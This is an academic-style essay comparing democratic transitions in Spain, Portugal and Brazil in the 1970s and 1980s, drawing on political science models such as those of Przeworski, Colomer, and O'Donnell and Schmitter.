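Officers were the exception. Sánchez Navarro counted 28 military men in the Cortes, of whom 13 voted no, including seven lieutenant-generals. Of the 14 who voted yes, four were members of the government and five were no longer on active service.

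### What the referendum gave Suárez

Spaniards voted on the law on December 15, 1976. According to MDWiki's *1976 Spanish political reform referendum*, turnout was 77.7 percent and 97.4 percent of valid votes were in favor. The bunker had urged Spaniards to vote no. Suárez had no party of his own, but the referendum gave him popular support that did not depend on the Cortes or the Movimiento. Hardliners could no longer plausibly claim that he was betraying a loyal majority.

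The 1976 referendum strengthened Suárez against the opposition too. The left had called for abstention because the government was controlling the transition, but only 22.3 percent of voters abstained. By comparison, *Datos comparativos entre los referendum de 1976 y 1978* (1978), a newspaper analysis, reported 32.3 percent abstention in the constitutional referendum two years later, when most of the left campaigned for a yes. However, the 1976 ballot offered a choice between reform and Franco's system, and the government controlled television, so the result did not show that Spaniards preferred Suárez's plan to the opposition's.

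### Colomer's model of the bargain

*Transitions by Agreement* defines Spain's factions by how they ranked continuity, reform and rupture. These three options can be ranked in six ways, which allows finer distinctions than a division into hardliners, softliners and opposition.

| Ranking, best to worst | A likely example in Spain |
|---|---|
| Continuity, rupture, reform | Bunker members who thought reform a dishonest form of surrender |
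| Continuity, reform, rupture | Cautious loyalists in the Cortes |
| Reform, continuity, rupture | Ministers who wanted a limited opening |
| Reform, rupture, continuity | Suárez's government once in office |
| Rupture, reform, continuity | Socialists and Communists |
| Rupture, continuity, reform | Revolutionaries who feared that reform would save the old order |

The middle four groups all prefer reform to their worst outcome, so agreement is possible but not assured. Colomer found that a pact is possible in games whose equilibrium is deficient, meaning that both players would be better off with some other outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma, which Colomer (2000) also uses in *Strategic Transitions*, is one such game. The version below applies it to Suárez and the loyalists in the Cortes, with invented payoffs from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and Suárez's payoff listed first.

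| | The Cortes approves | The Cortes blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Suárez keeps to terms the right can accept | Reform by law: 3, 3 | Franco's system survives: 1, 4 |
| Suárez adopts the opposition's terms | Reform becomes a break: 4, 1 | Open conflict: 2, 2 |

Suárez gains by adopting the opposition's terms and the loyalists in the Cortes gain by blocking, regardless of what the other side does. They therefore end up in open conflict, although both would prefer reform by law. A pact can prevent this if each side trusts the other to keep it. The vote of November 1976 fits one of Colomer's three kinds of transition by agreement, in which members of the ruling bloc agree on reform among themselves.

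Suárez could write the electoral concessions into the law, but his other assurances were only verbal. Once the Cortes had voted, he was free to break those assurances and take the payoff of 4.

### The Communist Party and the June election

The right cared most about keeping the Communist Party illegal. Even after the Cortes amended the penal code in July 1976, it still banned parties under "international discipline" that aimed at a totalitarian system, wording meant for the Communists. Suárez met the senior generals that September, and many left believing that he would not legalize the party.

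Several things changed Suárez's mind about legalizing the Communist Party. An election without the Communists would have looked fraudulent abroad and to much of the opposition. In January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a labor lawyers' office in Madrid, and the party responded with a huge, disciplined funeral. Suárez then secretly met the party's leader, Santiago Carrillo. He legalized the party on April 9, during the Easter holiday, and within days its leaders accepted the monarchy and the flag that Franco's side had fought under. The extrication game requires this kind of commitment from moderates, though here much of it became public only after the regime had made its own concession.

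The navy minister resigned, and the army's leaders publicly disapproved but said they would obey. Arias, who had voted for the reform law, told an interviewer that month that he had trusted the "assurances the chamber was receiving". The legalization had persuaded him to run for the Senate with Alianza Popular, but he lost.

In the election of June 15, 1977, Suárez's new coalition, the Union of the Democratic Center (UCD), won 34 percent of the vote and 165 of the 350 seats in the lower house. Suárez thus had substantial electoral support, unlike the reformers without voters in the extrication game. The Socialists came second with 118 seats. The Communists took about 9 percent of the vote, and Alianza Popular won 16 seats. About 80 members of the old Cortes sat in the new parliament. Of those who had voted against the reform, only Piñar ever won a seat, in 1979.

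### The Moncloa Pacts

The UCD had no majority, and by mid-1977 annual inflation was above 25 percent. In October the government and the main parties signed the Moncloa Pacts.

The left accepted a cap of about 22 percent on wage increases in 1978. The cap was based on expected rather than past inflation, so workers whose pay had lagged behind prices would not catch up. The Communists, who had influence over the Workers' Commissions, the largest union movement, strongly supported the deal. In return, the government promised a progressive income tax, more spending on unemployment benefits and schools, and the repeal of many of Franco's restrictions on speech and assembly. Employers got wage restraint but could expect higher taxes. Alianza Popular signed the economic agreement but refused to sign the political one.

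Inflation fell to about 16 percent by the end of 1978, but unemployment kept rising and the government was slow to carry out some of the reforms, so workers bore much of the early hardship. In October 1977 parliament had also passed an amnesty that covered Franco's officials as well as his opponents. Linz (1990), in *Transiciones a la democracia*, called the Spanish route both a negotiated reform and a negotiated break. Both terms fit, because the bargain began in the Cortes and later widened to include the opposition.

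### The coup attempt of 1981

On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards seized the lower house while it was voting on a successor to Suárez, who had resigned. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The plotters told other commanders that King Juan Carlos supported them. The king telephoned the regional commanders to deny it. After one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution. Tejero surrendered on February 24.

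Hardliners had many grievances by then, including ETA's killings, self-government for the regions and the legalization of the Communists. The coup attempt shows that moderates had not simply invented the military threat, of which the officers' votes in 1976 were already solid evidence. It also shows how useful legal continuity with Franco's regime was, because officers who disliked democracy still owed obedience to the commander in chief Franco had chosen.

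### Did Franco's loyalists misjudge their own men?

The standard account credits the king, Suárez and Fernández-Miranda with skillful statecraft. Treisman attributes the same events to a mistake by Franco's loyalists, who misjudged the men they promoted. The king is his best example. *Framing the State in Times of Transition*, a volume from the United States Institute of Peace, recounts that Franco personally supervised the future king's education and trusted him completely as an heir.

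Suárez is harder to classify. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez show that as head of the Movimiento he worked against both Fraga's and Garrigues's reforms, arguing that they went too far. In June 1976 he objected to a plan that would have let the Communists take part even indirectly in the coming referendum campaign, calling that a limit the government could not cross, but ten months later he legalized their party.

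Suárez may have been blocking his rivals' reforms so that he could lead his own, as Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez tentatively suggest. In that case he resembles the liberalizer in Przeworski's game who hides his preferences from the hardliners. Or his preferences may have changed with his job, in which case the Council of the Realm judged him correctly when it put him on the list. His justice minister said that Suárez avoided discussing those months. Either way, an observer looking for softliners in early 1976 would not have picked him. The members of the Cortes made a different mistake. They understood the law but overestimated their chances in a free election and the worth of Suárez's assurances.

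### The role of labor

Other scholars think the statecraft account starts too late and focuses too much on leaders. Joe Foweraker's *Making Democracy in Spain* traces how labor activists around Jerez, in the south, won posts in Franco's official union from the 1950s on and used them to build an illegal movement. Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney argued that labor protest destabilized the regime and pushed its reformers to seek a way out.

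The strikes of early 1976 help explain why Suárez offered so much more than Arias had. A parliament that excluded the left could have passed a limited reform, but it would then have had to govern against the unions. Nobody tried this, so it is unknown whether the unions could have wrecked such a settlement. Strikes do not explain the vote of November 1976, a later step, as well. Sánchez-Cuenca tested whether rising protest caused members' votes and rejected that explanation, and a general strike that the left called for November 12, four days before the debate, did not halt the country.

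Spaniards later saw something close to a stalemate between the regime and the opposition. Linz and Stepan report in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that, in a poll taken ten years after Franco's death, only 13 percent thought the regime could have continued unchanged, and only 18 percent thought the opposition had been strong enough to overthrow it. Protest made it harder for the rulers to keep the regime unchanged but did not give the opposition the power to replace them. It probably did not create the split, which Girón had made public two years before the great strikes, but it helped the softliners who wanted the most far-reaching reform.

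## Portugal: a coup by junior officers, 1974 to 1976

In Spain, ministers and members of parliament split over reform, and most of the army's leaders disliked the result but obeyed. Portugal's dictatorship had ended a year and a half before Franco's death, when a conspiracy of captains and majors overthrew it on April 25, 1974. Its government had never produced a serious reform. António de Oliveira Salazar, a civilian, had created the regime, which was called the New State. Officers protected it but did not run it, so the generals and the captains had very different stakes in its survival.

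### Caetano's stalled opening

Marcelo Caetano, a law professor, became prime minister in September 1968 after illness incapacitated Salazar. Oliveira notes in *Sense of Hopelessness* that the change raised expectations of liberalization. For the 1969 election, Caetano put known critics of the regime on the single party's lists. Fernandes (2006) writes in *La libéralisation politique des régimes autoritaires* that such elections let a government establish a limited pluralism.

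These deputies, the "liberal wing", were the closest the New State had to softliners. Fernandes (2007), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Pro-Democracy Semi-Oppositions*, treats them as a semi-opposition, critics who work inside a regime. The assembly's majority voted down their proposals, and their best-known member, Francisco Sá Carneiro, resigned in January 1973. They had no troops and no organized following. Caetano depended on President Américo Tomás, a hardliner who could dismiss him. Linz (1990), in *Transições para a democracia*, compares Caetano's failure to what might have happened in Spain if Arias had stayed in office.

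### Why the captains rebelled

Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Africa since 1961, first in Angola and later in Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. Captains led the companies that did much of the fighting, and they served tour after tour. Young men stopped applying to the military academy, so the army made conscripts officers to fill the gap.

In July 1973 the government tried to keep these men with a decree that let them join the permanent corps after a short course. Their years as conscripts would count toward seniority, so they could overtake captains who had completed the full academy program. When career officers protested, a second decree in August protected majors and above but not captains, which in effect divided the officer corps by rank.

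Officers serving in Guinea-Bissau signed a protest on August 28, and the Captains' Movement took shape in September. The government appointed a commission to review officers' cases one by one. According to 50 Anos 25 de Abril's *A reunião de Óbidos, 1 de dezembro de 1973* (2024), a circular of November 1 described the movement as nonpolitical and urged a collective response if the army disciplined the Guinea petitioners.

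That claim was useful whether or not it was sincere. A complaint about promotions gave officers a fairly safe reason to meet, and by the time anyone proposed a coup, they knew who would join. In terms of Przeworski's tipping diagram, they had learned much about one another's intentions before taking the largest risk.

The government backed down over the decrees within months, but the conspiracy kept growing, so the officers cannot have been motivated only by their careers. Skórzyński (2025) describes how a dispute about their own treatment became a plan to end the wars. Since the government was determined to go on fighting, the officers had to remove it. Their movement, soon renamed the Armed Forces Movement (MFA), adopted a program of holding free elections and abolishing the New State.

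In February 1974 General António de Spínola, the deputy chief of the general staff, published a book arguing, as the captains did, that Portugal could not win in Africa by force. Caetano dismissed him and his superior, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, on March 14. Two days later a regiment from Caldas da Rainha marched on Lisbon but had to turn back.

### April 25, 1974

Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho planned the second attempt. Units moved before dawn on a signal broadcast by radio, and a column under Captain Salgueiro Maia occupied the square where several ministries stood. A loyal brigadier brought up tanks and ordered them to fire, but his men refused. The generals still had their rank, but men of the captains' generation commanded the companies and squadrons, and few of their soldiers wanted another tour in Africa. Middlebrook's *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin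 America and Latin Europe* records that scholars at a 1980 conference attributed the speed of the change partly to the old regime's extraordinary weakness.

The rebels told civilians by radio to stay at home, but thousands came out. They surrounded the barracks where Caetano had taken refuge and gave the soldiers carnations. Caetano surrendered to Spínola, saying that he did not want power to fall into the street. The secret police killed four people that day by firing into a crowd.

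The coup was largely over when the crowds gathered, but they changed what the officers could do afterward. Spínola had wanted to release only some of the political prisoners, and public pressure helped free them all. Huge marches on May 1 then gave the MFA popular backing, which it worked to keep. The army had intended to replace a government, but now it had to deal with strikes, new unions and neighborhood committees.

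### Spínola against the captains

The MFA handed formal power to a junta of seven senior officers, and Spínola became president. He wanted a strong presidency and a federation with the colonies, approved by referendum, while the captains wanted a quick end to the wars. Rezola, in *Del Movimiento de los Capitanes al Consejo de la Revolución*, shows that the provisional constitution of May 1974 left the captains with little more than seats on a Council of State. They rebuilt their Coordinating Committee, arguing that someone had to watch over the MFA's program.

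In July the prime minister, Adelino da Palma Carlos, asked for greater powers and an early presidential election, which would probably have made Spínola hard to remove. The Council of State refused and Palma Carlos resigned. His successor, Colonel Vasco Gonçalves, came from the Coordinating Committee. That month the committee also forced Spínola to accept a law recognizing the colonies' right to independence.

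Spínola then looked for popular allies of his own, calling on a "silent majority" to rally in Lisbon on September 28. Left-wing civilians put up barricades, the MFA stopped the rally, and he resigned. Middlebrook reports the historian Kenneth Maxwell's argument that African liberation movements, including Mozambique's FRELIMO, also allied with the MFA's leftist officers until decolonization was complete.

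### The revolution of 1975

On March 11, 1975, officers close to Spínola attempted a coup and failed. The MFA replaced the junta with a Council of the Revolution made up of officers. The council nationalized the banks and insurance companies. Farm workers in the south occupied more than a million hectares of large estates, and workers took over hundreds of firms.

The MFA had by now begun to split three ways. Gonçalves and his followers had close ties to the Communist Party and drew on the Soviet model. Carvalho, who led the internal security command COPCON, gathered units that wanted a revolution run by workers' and soldiers' assemblies. Ernesto Melo Antunes, Vítor Alves and other moderate officers wanted socialism too, but through parliament and elections.

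The MFA had promised a Constituent Assembly within a year. Two weeks before the vote, the Council made the parties sign a pact. Gómez Fortes, in *De la revolución hacia la democracia representativa*, finds that the parties accepted it with almost no negotiation and got only the election in return. They expected an elected assembly to overshadow the officers soon.

About 92 percent of voters turned out on April 25, 1975. The Socialists won 38 percent and Sá Carneiro's center-right Popular Democrats (PPD) 26 percent. The Communists, who had far more influence in the unions and the government than these parties, took only 12 percent. Some officers had urged undecided voters to cast blank ballots, but only 7 percent of ballots were blank or spoiled.

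The election did not give the winners power, and for months the officers in control treated their revolutionary legitimacy as superior to the election result. In July the MFA's assembly adopted a plan for popular councils that Gómez Fortes likens to the Soviet system. The Socialists and the PPD left the government, and Mário Soares, the Socialist leader, organized mass rallies with the support of the Catholic Church. In the north, where many families owned small farms, crowds attacked Communist offices.

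The election, however, gave moderate officers an argument against their colleagues. In August nine members of the Council, soon known as the Group of Nine, published a document rejecting the East European model and defending pluralist democracy. Tavares and Albuquerque (2025), in *A influência do pacto MFA-Partidos na formação da eleição do Presidente*, judge that the election results decisively strengthened these officers. The moderates could now claim to speak for nearly two-thirds of the voters, and wavering officers could see which side the country was likely to accept. In September the moderates won a majority on the Council and Gonçalves lost the premiership.

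Meanwhile, discipline in the army was breaking down, and soldiers' committees were debating orders. In November construction workers besieged the Constituent Assembly, and the military command took no action against them. When the Council moved to replace Carvalho as commander of the Lisbon region, paratroopers seized several air bases on November 25. Commandos following a plan directed by Lieutenant Colonel António Ramalho Eanes retook the bases, and the Communist Party did not call its supporters into the streets. Participants still disagree about who ordered the paratroopers to move, so claims that the Communists planned a coup remain unproven.

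### Officers and parties bargain again

The victory made a better bargain possible for the parties, but the officers did not leave politics. At the Council's first meeting afterward, one member claimed a "right of tutelage" over the parties. The PPD asked the Constituent Assembly to seek a revision of the pact. The Socialists also wanted a revision, but they voted against the request to avoid offending their allies on the Council. After the Council showed it was willing, the Socialists proposed the same text, and all but the Communists voted for it.

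Gómez Fortes found from the Council's minutes, which opened to researchers in 1999, that the officers cared most about influencing the choice of president and having the right to review laws. Some hoped to put off a presidential election altogether because they feared that a directly elected president would weaken the Council. In January 1976 the officers also demanded the power to name the prime minister, which the lawyer who drafted the demand later described as a bargaining device. The parties and the Council signed the second pact on February 26.

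| | First pact, April 1975 | Second pact, February 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of president | The MFA's assembly and the legislature vote together | Citizens vote directly |
| MFA's assembly | A sovereign body of the state | No longer exists |
| Constitutional review of laws | The Council of the Revolution | The Council, with advice from a legal commission |
| Laws on the armed forces | The Council | The Council |

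The moderate officers and the Socialists needed each other. The officers had no party and no votes, and could not easily have governed alone after an election with such a high turnout. The Socialists needed someone to restore discipline in the army and to stop the reaction against the revolution from swinging far to the right. They also expected a pact with the officers to help contain the PPD.

In exchange, the parties let unelected officers keep reserved powers, and the Council chose its own new members. In June 1976 voters elected Eanes, a Council member backed by the main parties, as president. The constitution also declared the nationalizations irreversible. But the second pact provided for the arrangement with the officers to end, and a constitutional revision abolished the Council in 1982. Gómez Fortes finds that the Council had almost never used its review power against parliament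 or the government.

Historians disagree about who led the transition. According to Rezola, José Medeiros Ferreira and Josep Sánchez Cervelló credit the military, António Reis stresses the parties, and Boaventura de Sousa Santos stresses the popular movement. Soldiers decided each change of direction by force, which favors the first view. But the moderate officers of November 1975 were defending a program that voters had already endorsed, and without the election they would have had much less reason to expect the country to follow them.

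### Does Portugal refute the softliner theory?

The captains do not fit O'Donnell and Schmitter's definition of softliners. In the passage that Biekart quotes, softliners helped to set up the regime and usually hold important positions in it. Most of the captains were born after Salazar took power, and none held high office. They rebelled over a war and their careers, and nobody in the government negotiated an opening with them. They fit Przeworski's version even less well, because they seized power without first seeking support outside the regime.

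Portugal is not the clearest kind of counterexample either, in which unarmed opponents force a united regime to open. In his 1979 paper, Schmitter listed four ways authoritarian rule can end, and one was a seizure of power by a faction of the regime's participants.

Fishman's *Rethinking State and Regime* (1990) helps make the broader version precise by separating the regime (the rulers and the rules by which they govern) from the state (the army, police and administration). In Spain, part of the regime led the transition while the army stood aside or disapproved. In Portugal, the state split, and one segment of the army overthrew the regime.

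Unlike many accounts of softliners, this version is supported by evidence from before the coup, since the petition, the circulars and the dismissal of two generals all show the division before April 25. But it explains less, because almost any successful coup requires the armed forces to divide or stand aside, and most coups do not bring democracy. Portugal might well have become a left-wing military regime in 1975.

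The war seems a more direct cause of the captains' revolt than divisions within the elite, since the liberal wing had been complaining since 1969 without shaking the regime. A defender of the original theory can still point to *One, two, three MFA* (2012), which argues that the movement was more than a professional grievance and grew out of divisions in the ruling classes, the long war and the economic crisis. The failure of Caetano's opening probably also mattered, because it left no legal way to end the war.

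The theory explains the struggle among the officers who won the coup much better than it explains the coup itself. By the summer of 1975, rival military factions were competing for popular allies. The Socialists, the Church and the northern smallholders backed the moderates, while the Communists, the far left and the farm workers of the south backed their opponents. The moderates had more voters on their side and won, but only after they had also won a military confrontation.

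### A different democracy from Spain's?

Several scholars argue that Portugal's rupture produced a more participatory democracy than Spain's negotiated reform. Fernandes, in *Patterns of civil society after authoritarianism*, gives three reasons. Popular movements helped write the new rules, which gave their organizations legal recognition and access to public money. Redistribution left ordinary people with more resources for organizing. Leaders and citizens also came to accept collective action as a normal part of politics.

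His evidence is mostly about membership. In a 1990 survey, 64 percent of Portuguese belonged to no association, compared with 77 percent of Spaniards. Union density that year was 32 percent in Portugal and 18 percent in Spain. Older habits cannot easily explain the gap. In the early 1930s Spain had one association for every 1,556 citizens, while Portugal had one for every 6,436, and Spanish workers were also more active in the last years of the dictatorships.

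The gap may have narrowed later. By about 2000 overall membership was almost equal, at 43 percent in Portugal and 42 percent in Spain, although 58 percent of the Portuguese and 49 percent of the Spaniards participated actively. Some of the early figures also overstate Portugal's lead. The Portuguese surveys from 1978 and 1984 counted participants as well as members, and the country's union density of 61 percent in 1975 may partly reflect the dictatorship's compulsory unions.

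Fishman (2019), in *Democratic Practice*, makes a broader comparison of how the two countries handle protest, housing, news media, schools and austerity. One chapter, *How Democratic Practice Matters*, finds that Portugal did better at creating jobs, limiting poverty and improving education. A later article, *Portugal antes e depois da democracia*, finds that Portugal outperforms its southern European neighbors on some points but still has major deficits.

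The contrast in associations fits the argument well, since Portugal overtook Spain only after the revolution. The economic differences are harder to attribute to events in 1975. Spain's high unemployment has many possible causes, and comparing two countries cannot separate the effect of a revolution from the effects of their other differences.

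## Brazil: a liberalization run by the military, 1974 to 1985

General Ernesto Geisel became president of Brazil six weeks before Portugal's captains rebelled, with a plan to relax a military dictatorship from the top. He promised a slow, gradual and secure opening. The opening took eleven years and ended, contrary to Geisel's intention, with an opposition politician winning the presidency.

The armed forces had seized power in 1964 from President João Goulart, whose left-wing reforms alarmed them. Unlike the juntas that later ruled Chile and Argentina, they kept parties, a Congress and regular elections for most offices. Generals served as president for fixed terms, and Congress ratified each one. From 1965 the two legal parties were ARENA, which supported the government, and the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), which could criticize it but had no real prospect of power. Institutional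 Act No. 5 (AI-5), a decree of December 1968, let the president close Congress, remove politicians from office and hold suspects without habeas corpus.

### Two factions in uniform

The officers began to divide within months of the coup. Koonings (2010), in *O “exército político” brasileiro*, traces the softliners to the Superior War School, where a group of officers had worked out a doctrine of national security and development. They wanted military supervision of politics to last and thought it needed a legal and electoral basis. The hardliners were closer to the troops and cared more about crushing the regime's enemies than about legal forms. Geisel was chief of military staff to the first military president, Humberto Castelo Branco, and the two men tried and failed to keep the hardliner Artur da Costa e Silva from becoming the next president. Unlike Suárez in Spain, Geisel was therefore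 recognizable as a softliner years before the opening.

After 1967 the hardliners' main stronghold was the security services. The army's new intelligence center reported directly to the army minister. In 1969 the army in São Paulo set up a secret unit, partly funded by local businessmen, to arrest and interrogate suspects. It became the model for a national network known as DOI-CODI. The network's units combined soldiers and police, worked largely outside the normal chain of command, and routinely used torture. Koonings estimates that the armed resistance they fought never had more than a few hundred members. By 1974 the military had declared victory over the resistance, but the units kept operating.

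Geisel owed his office to Emílio Médici, the president under whom repression had been worst. According to Koonings, the choice made sense because the guerrillas' defeat made a milder government seem possible, and the likely end of the economic boom meant the regime would need more civilian support. Having a brother as army minister also helped Geisel.

### Why Geisel wanted allies outside the army

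Stepan gives the best-known explanation of the opening in *Rethinking Military Politics*. He argues that military leaders had strengthened the intelligence services to secure their own power, then found that these services threatened them, so they looked for civilian allies. Geisel's partner in this was General Golbery do Couto e Silva, his chief of civilian staff, who had founded the National Information Service (SNI) in 1964 and later said he had created a monster.

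The press, the Catholic Church and the bar association could each help the president, even if they wanted him out of office. A president who relies on secret services for information may hear only their version of a death in custody. Newspapers can print another version, priests can collect testimony from families, and lawyers can demand an inquiry. The president can then tell his fellow generals that the interrogators are disgracing the army.

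Some of the approaches were secret. Pitts recounts in *Until the Storm Passes* that Golbery met Paulo Evaristo Arns, the archbishop of São Paulo and a persistent advocate for political prisoners, in August 1974. Early in 1975, Golbery told two MDB leaders in confidence that Geisel hoped to repeal AI-5. The government also withdrew its censors from the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* that January.

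The security services treated Golbery as an enemy. After they arrested Marco Antônio Tavares Coelho, a Communist leader and former member of Congress, his interrogators tried to make him confess that Golbery had helped his party. Geisel later said that he had to fight on two fronts, against the communists and against those who were fighting the communists.

Geisel wanted to control repression and was prepared to keep using it. According to a declassified CIA memorandum of April 1974, he agreed that the army could continue to execute "dangerous subversives" if General João Figueiredo, the new head of the SNI, approved each case. This supports Stepan's view that the dispute was about authority, but it makes Geisel look much less humane than the word "softliner" suggests.

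Some officers also thought governing was bad for the army. *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy* (Stepan and Fitzpatrick 1985) reports that at least five active-duty generals and admirals complained about shrinking budgets and argued that the military could lobby better from outside the government. US government estimates show military spending falling from 1.4 percent of national income in 1972 to 0.7 percent in 1981. High inflation makes such figures unreliable, but four other data sets also showed a decline.

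The liberalization was not a plan for democracy. In 1973 Médici's chief of civilian staff asked Samuel Huntington for advice, and Huntington's twelve-page report recommended relaxing controls to keep the regime stable. Geisel spoke of a "relative democracy", in which voters would choose legislators but the opposition could not win power. In July 1974 his private secretary drafted an electoral calendar that would have kept the regime in power until at least 2004.

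### The election of 1974

Geisel allowed a fairly free congressional election in November 1974 because he expected his party, ARENA, to win. The economy had grown by more than 10 percent a year since 1968. In September the party's president predicted victory in every Senate race but one.

The MDB turned from constitutional questions to wages and the cost of living, using a campaign manual written by sociologists whom the regime had driven out of the universities. Each party also received free television time. In São Paulo, the MDB's Senate candidate, Orestes Quércia, trailed by 75 percent to 7 in an April poll but led by 61 to 33 the day before the vote.

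The MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake and 160 of the 364 seats in the lower house, enough to block constitutional amendments, which needed a two-thirds majority. Figueiredo cursed the voters, and Geisel's secretary asked what else one could expect from such people. Golbery answered that the voters would improve with practice.

In Przeworski's liberalization game, rulers liberalize because they expect society to enter the official institutions and the result to be only a broader dictatorship. The MDB did enter them, running candidates under the regime's rules, taking its seats and promising not to seek revenge. But the game ends at that point, whereas Brazil's rulers had to face the same voters again every few years.

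### Herzog and the São Paulo command

The security services blamed the defeat on the banned Communist Party, which had helped some MDB candidates. They arrested about two thousand actual or suspected Communists in 1975. On October 25 Vladimir Herzog, the news director of São Paulo's public television station and a party member, reported voluntarily to the city's DOI-CODI for questioning and died that day. The army called his death a suicide and released a photograph of him hanging with his feet on the floor.

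Many prisoners had died before Herzog with little public reaction, but he was a prominent journalist, and newspapers could now report more. Eight thousand people attended an ecumenical service at São Paulo's cathedral despite police roadblocks. In January 1976, after a metalworker named Manoel Fiel Filho died in the building where Herzog had died, Geisel dismissed General Ednardo d'Ávila Melo, the army commander responsible for the building.

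The dismissal is probably the best single piece of evidence for Stepan's account. Public protest after Herzog's death had made another such death politically damaging, and when one occurred, Geisel used it to assert his authority over a commander who had failed to control his interrogators. The protest strengthened Geisel against the hardliners without making him dependent on the protesters. In 1975 and 1976 he also used AI-5 to remove ten opposition politicians from office.

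### Rewriting the rules

The regime's usual answer to an electoral threat was to change the rules before the next vote.

| Year | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A ban on most television campaigning | To deprive the MDB of its best medium | ARENA won that year's local elections |
| 1977 | Indirect election of governors and a third of senators | To keep the opposition from winning them | ARENA kept the Senate, but its members became harder to control |
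| 1979 | Abolition of ARENA and the MDB | To split the opposition | Five opposition parties formed, but the MDB's successor remained much the largest |
| 1981 | A ban on alliances, and compulsory voting for one party at every level | To stop opposition parties from combining | One of them merged with the MDB's successor |
| 1982 | Equal state delegations to the electoral college, and a two-thirds majority for amendments | To protect control of the presidency | The government kept a majority in the college, but only on paper |

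The 1977 changes began when the MDB blocked a judicial reform because it did not restore habeas corpus. Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and issued new rules by decree. The rules also lowered the majority needed for constitutional amendments from two-thirds to more than half, because ARENA could no longer count on two-thirds. British diplomats reported that Geisel's policy of relaxation was over.

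They were wrong, partly because Geisel then turned on the hardliners. His army minister, Sílvio Frota, was campaigning to succeed him with support from officers who opposed the opening. Geisel dismissed him on October 12, 1977, a public holiday. Frota summoned the army's senior commanders to Brasília, but Geisel's staff met them at the airport and took them to the president. Koonings notes that no military president had removed an army minister in this way before. With Figueiredo chosen as his successor, Geisel felt secure enough to give up AI-5, which lapsed at the start of 1979.

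ARENA's politicians resented the 1977 rules too, because Geisel evidently did not trust them to win elections. The rules let party conventions nominate candidates for governor, and everyone expected them to approve the generals' choices. In São Paulo, Paulo Maluf, a former mayor with few friends in the government, spent a year visiting delegates in their homes. Reporters expected him to withdraw once Geisel and Figueiredo had named their candidate. Maluf replied that he was obeying the president's own law, and in 1978 he won the nomination.

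Figueiredo took office in March 1979, and an amnesty that year let exiles return but also protected the regime's torturers. The party reform followed in December. ARENA became the Democratic Social Party (PDS), and the MDB became the PMDB. Yet in 1982, even with a rule that made voters choose the same party for every office, the opposition won ten of the 22 governorships at stake, including those of the three largest states, and the PDS lost its majority in the lower house.

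The regime could have stopped holding elections, but the softliners' central argument was that military rule needed elections. Each change in the electoral rules gained the government time but also gave voters another chance to show that they no longer supported it.

### Strikes and bombs

In May 1978 workers at a truck factory in São Bernardo, an industrial suburb of São Paulo, stopped their machines. The strike spread through the metal industry, and larger strikes followed in 1979 and 1980. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the head of the local metalworkers' union, led them. The 1980 strike lasted 41 days, and the government removed the union's leaders and jailed Lula, who had already helped to found the Workers' Party.

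These strikes came four years after the opening began, so they cannot have started it, but they did change the opposition. Pitts shows that politicians who had preferred to bargain among themselves began to defend strikers in Congress and on the streets, because they needed popular support to get the generals out of power.

The hardliners turned to terror. In August 1980 a letter bomb killed a secretary at the bar association's offices in Rio de Janeiro. On April 30, 1981, a bomb went off in a parked car at Riocentro, a Rio convention center where thousands of people were attending a May Day concert. The blast killed an army sergeant and badly wounded a captain, both from Rio's DOI-CODI, who had evidently brought the bomb to attack the event.

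The army's inquiry cleared both men and blamed the left. Figueiredo accepted its findings, and Golbery resigned in August after disagreements over the handling of the case and other matters. Figueiredo would not risk a fight with the army over an attack on a crowd, although Geisel had dismissed a commander over deaths in custody. The bomb still discredited the hardliners, who could no longer easily claim to be protecting the public from terrorists.

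The economy had also worsened. Oil and foreign loans became much more expensive, output fell sharply in 1981 and again in 1983, and inflation reached about 200 percent. Bunker, in *Debt and Democratization*, points out that scholars had blamed similar economic crisis and unrest for the 1964 coup. This time the generals made concessions. The studies he reviewed suggest that both sides had learned some unwritten rules. The opposition had to keep pushing or it would gain nothing, but pushing too hard would give the hardliners an excuse to intervene.

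### The campaign for direct elections

An electoral college made up of Congress and delegates from the state legislatures was due to choose Figueiredo's successor in January 1985. Dante de Oliveira, a PMDB deputy, proposed a constitutional amendment to let voters choose instead. Opposition governors, unions, the Church and well-known entertainers organized rallies under the slogan *Diretas Já* ("Direct elections now"). The rallies in Rio and São Paulo in April 1984 each drew around a million people, by press estimates.

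The lower house voted on April 25 with troops around Brasília. General Newton Cruz, the local commander, rode through the streets on a white horse, striking the hoods of cars whose drivers were honking for the amendment. The amendment received 298 votes, including 55 from the PDS, with only 65 against. But 113 deputies stayed away, and it fell 22 votes short of the 320 it needed. Under the rule that Geisel imposed in 1977, 240 would have been enough, but the regime had restored the two-thirds requirement in 1982. Even if the amendment had passed the lower house, the PDS might still have stopped it in the Senate.

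The governing party split during the next few months. Maluf won its presidential nomination using much the same methods as in 1978, and many PDS leaders detested him. The dissidents, who included Figueiredo's vice president, formed the Liberal Front and agreed to support the PMDB's candidate, Tancredo Neves, the cautious governor of Minas Gerais. Under the agreement, José Sarney, who had been president of the PDS until June, would run for vice president.

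Neves also had to reassure the army. Koonings writes that the army minister and the head of the SNI favored a new military intervention, and that hardliners spread false stories linking Neves to the Communists. Neves's skill and the resistance of other senior officers prevented a coup in September 1984. On January 15, 1985, the electoral college elected him president by 480 votes to 180.

The size of this majority fits Przeworski's tipping diagram. The PDS had started with more than half of the college's 686 members. Once enough of them had left to make a Neves victory likely, those who stayed with Maluf risked having no influence with the next government.

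Neves fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died in April. Sarney, who had led the dictatorship's party months before it lost power, became Brazil's first civilian president in 21 years. Brazilians did not elect a president directly until 1989.

### Who set the pace?

The argument that the military controlled liberalization is strongest for the beginning of the process. Geisel started to open the regime after the guerrillas had been defeated, while the economy was still growing and the legal opposition was weak, as O'Donnell and Schmitter's theory requires. The process was also slow enough for the generals to reverse parts of it. Middlebrook records that in October 1980, scholars at a conference of O'Donnell and Schmitter's project still classed Brazil as liberalizing rather than in transition to democracy.

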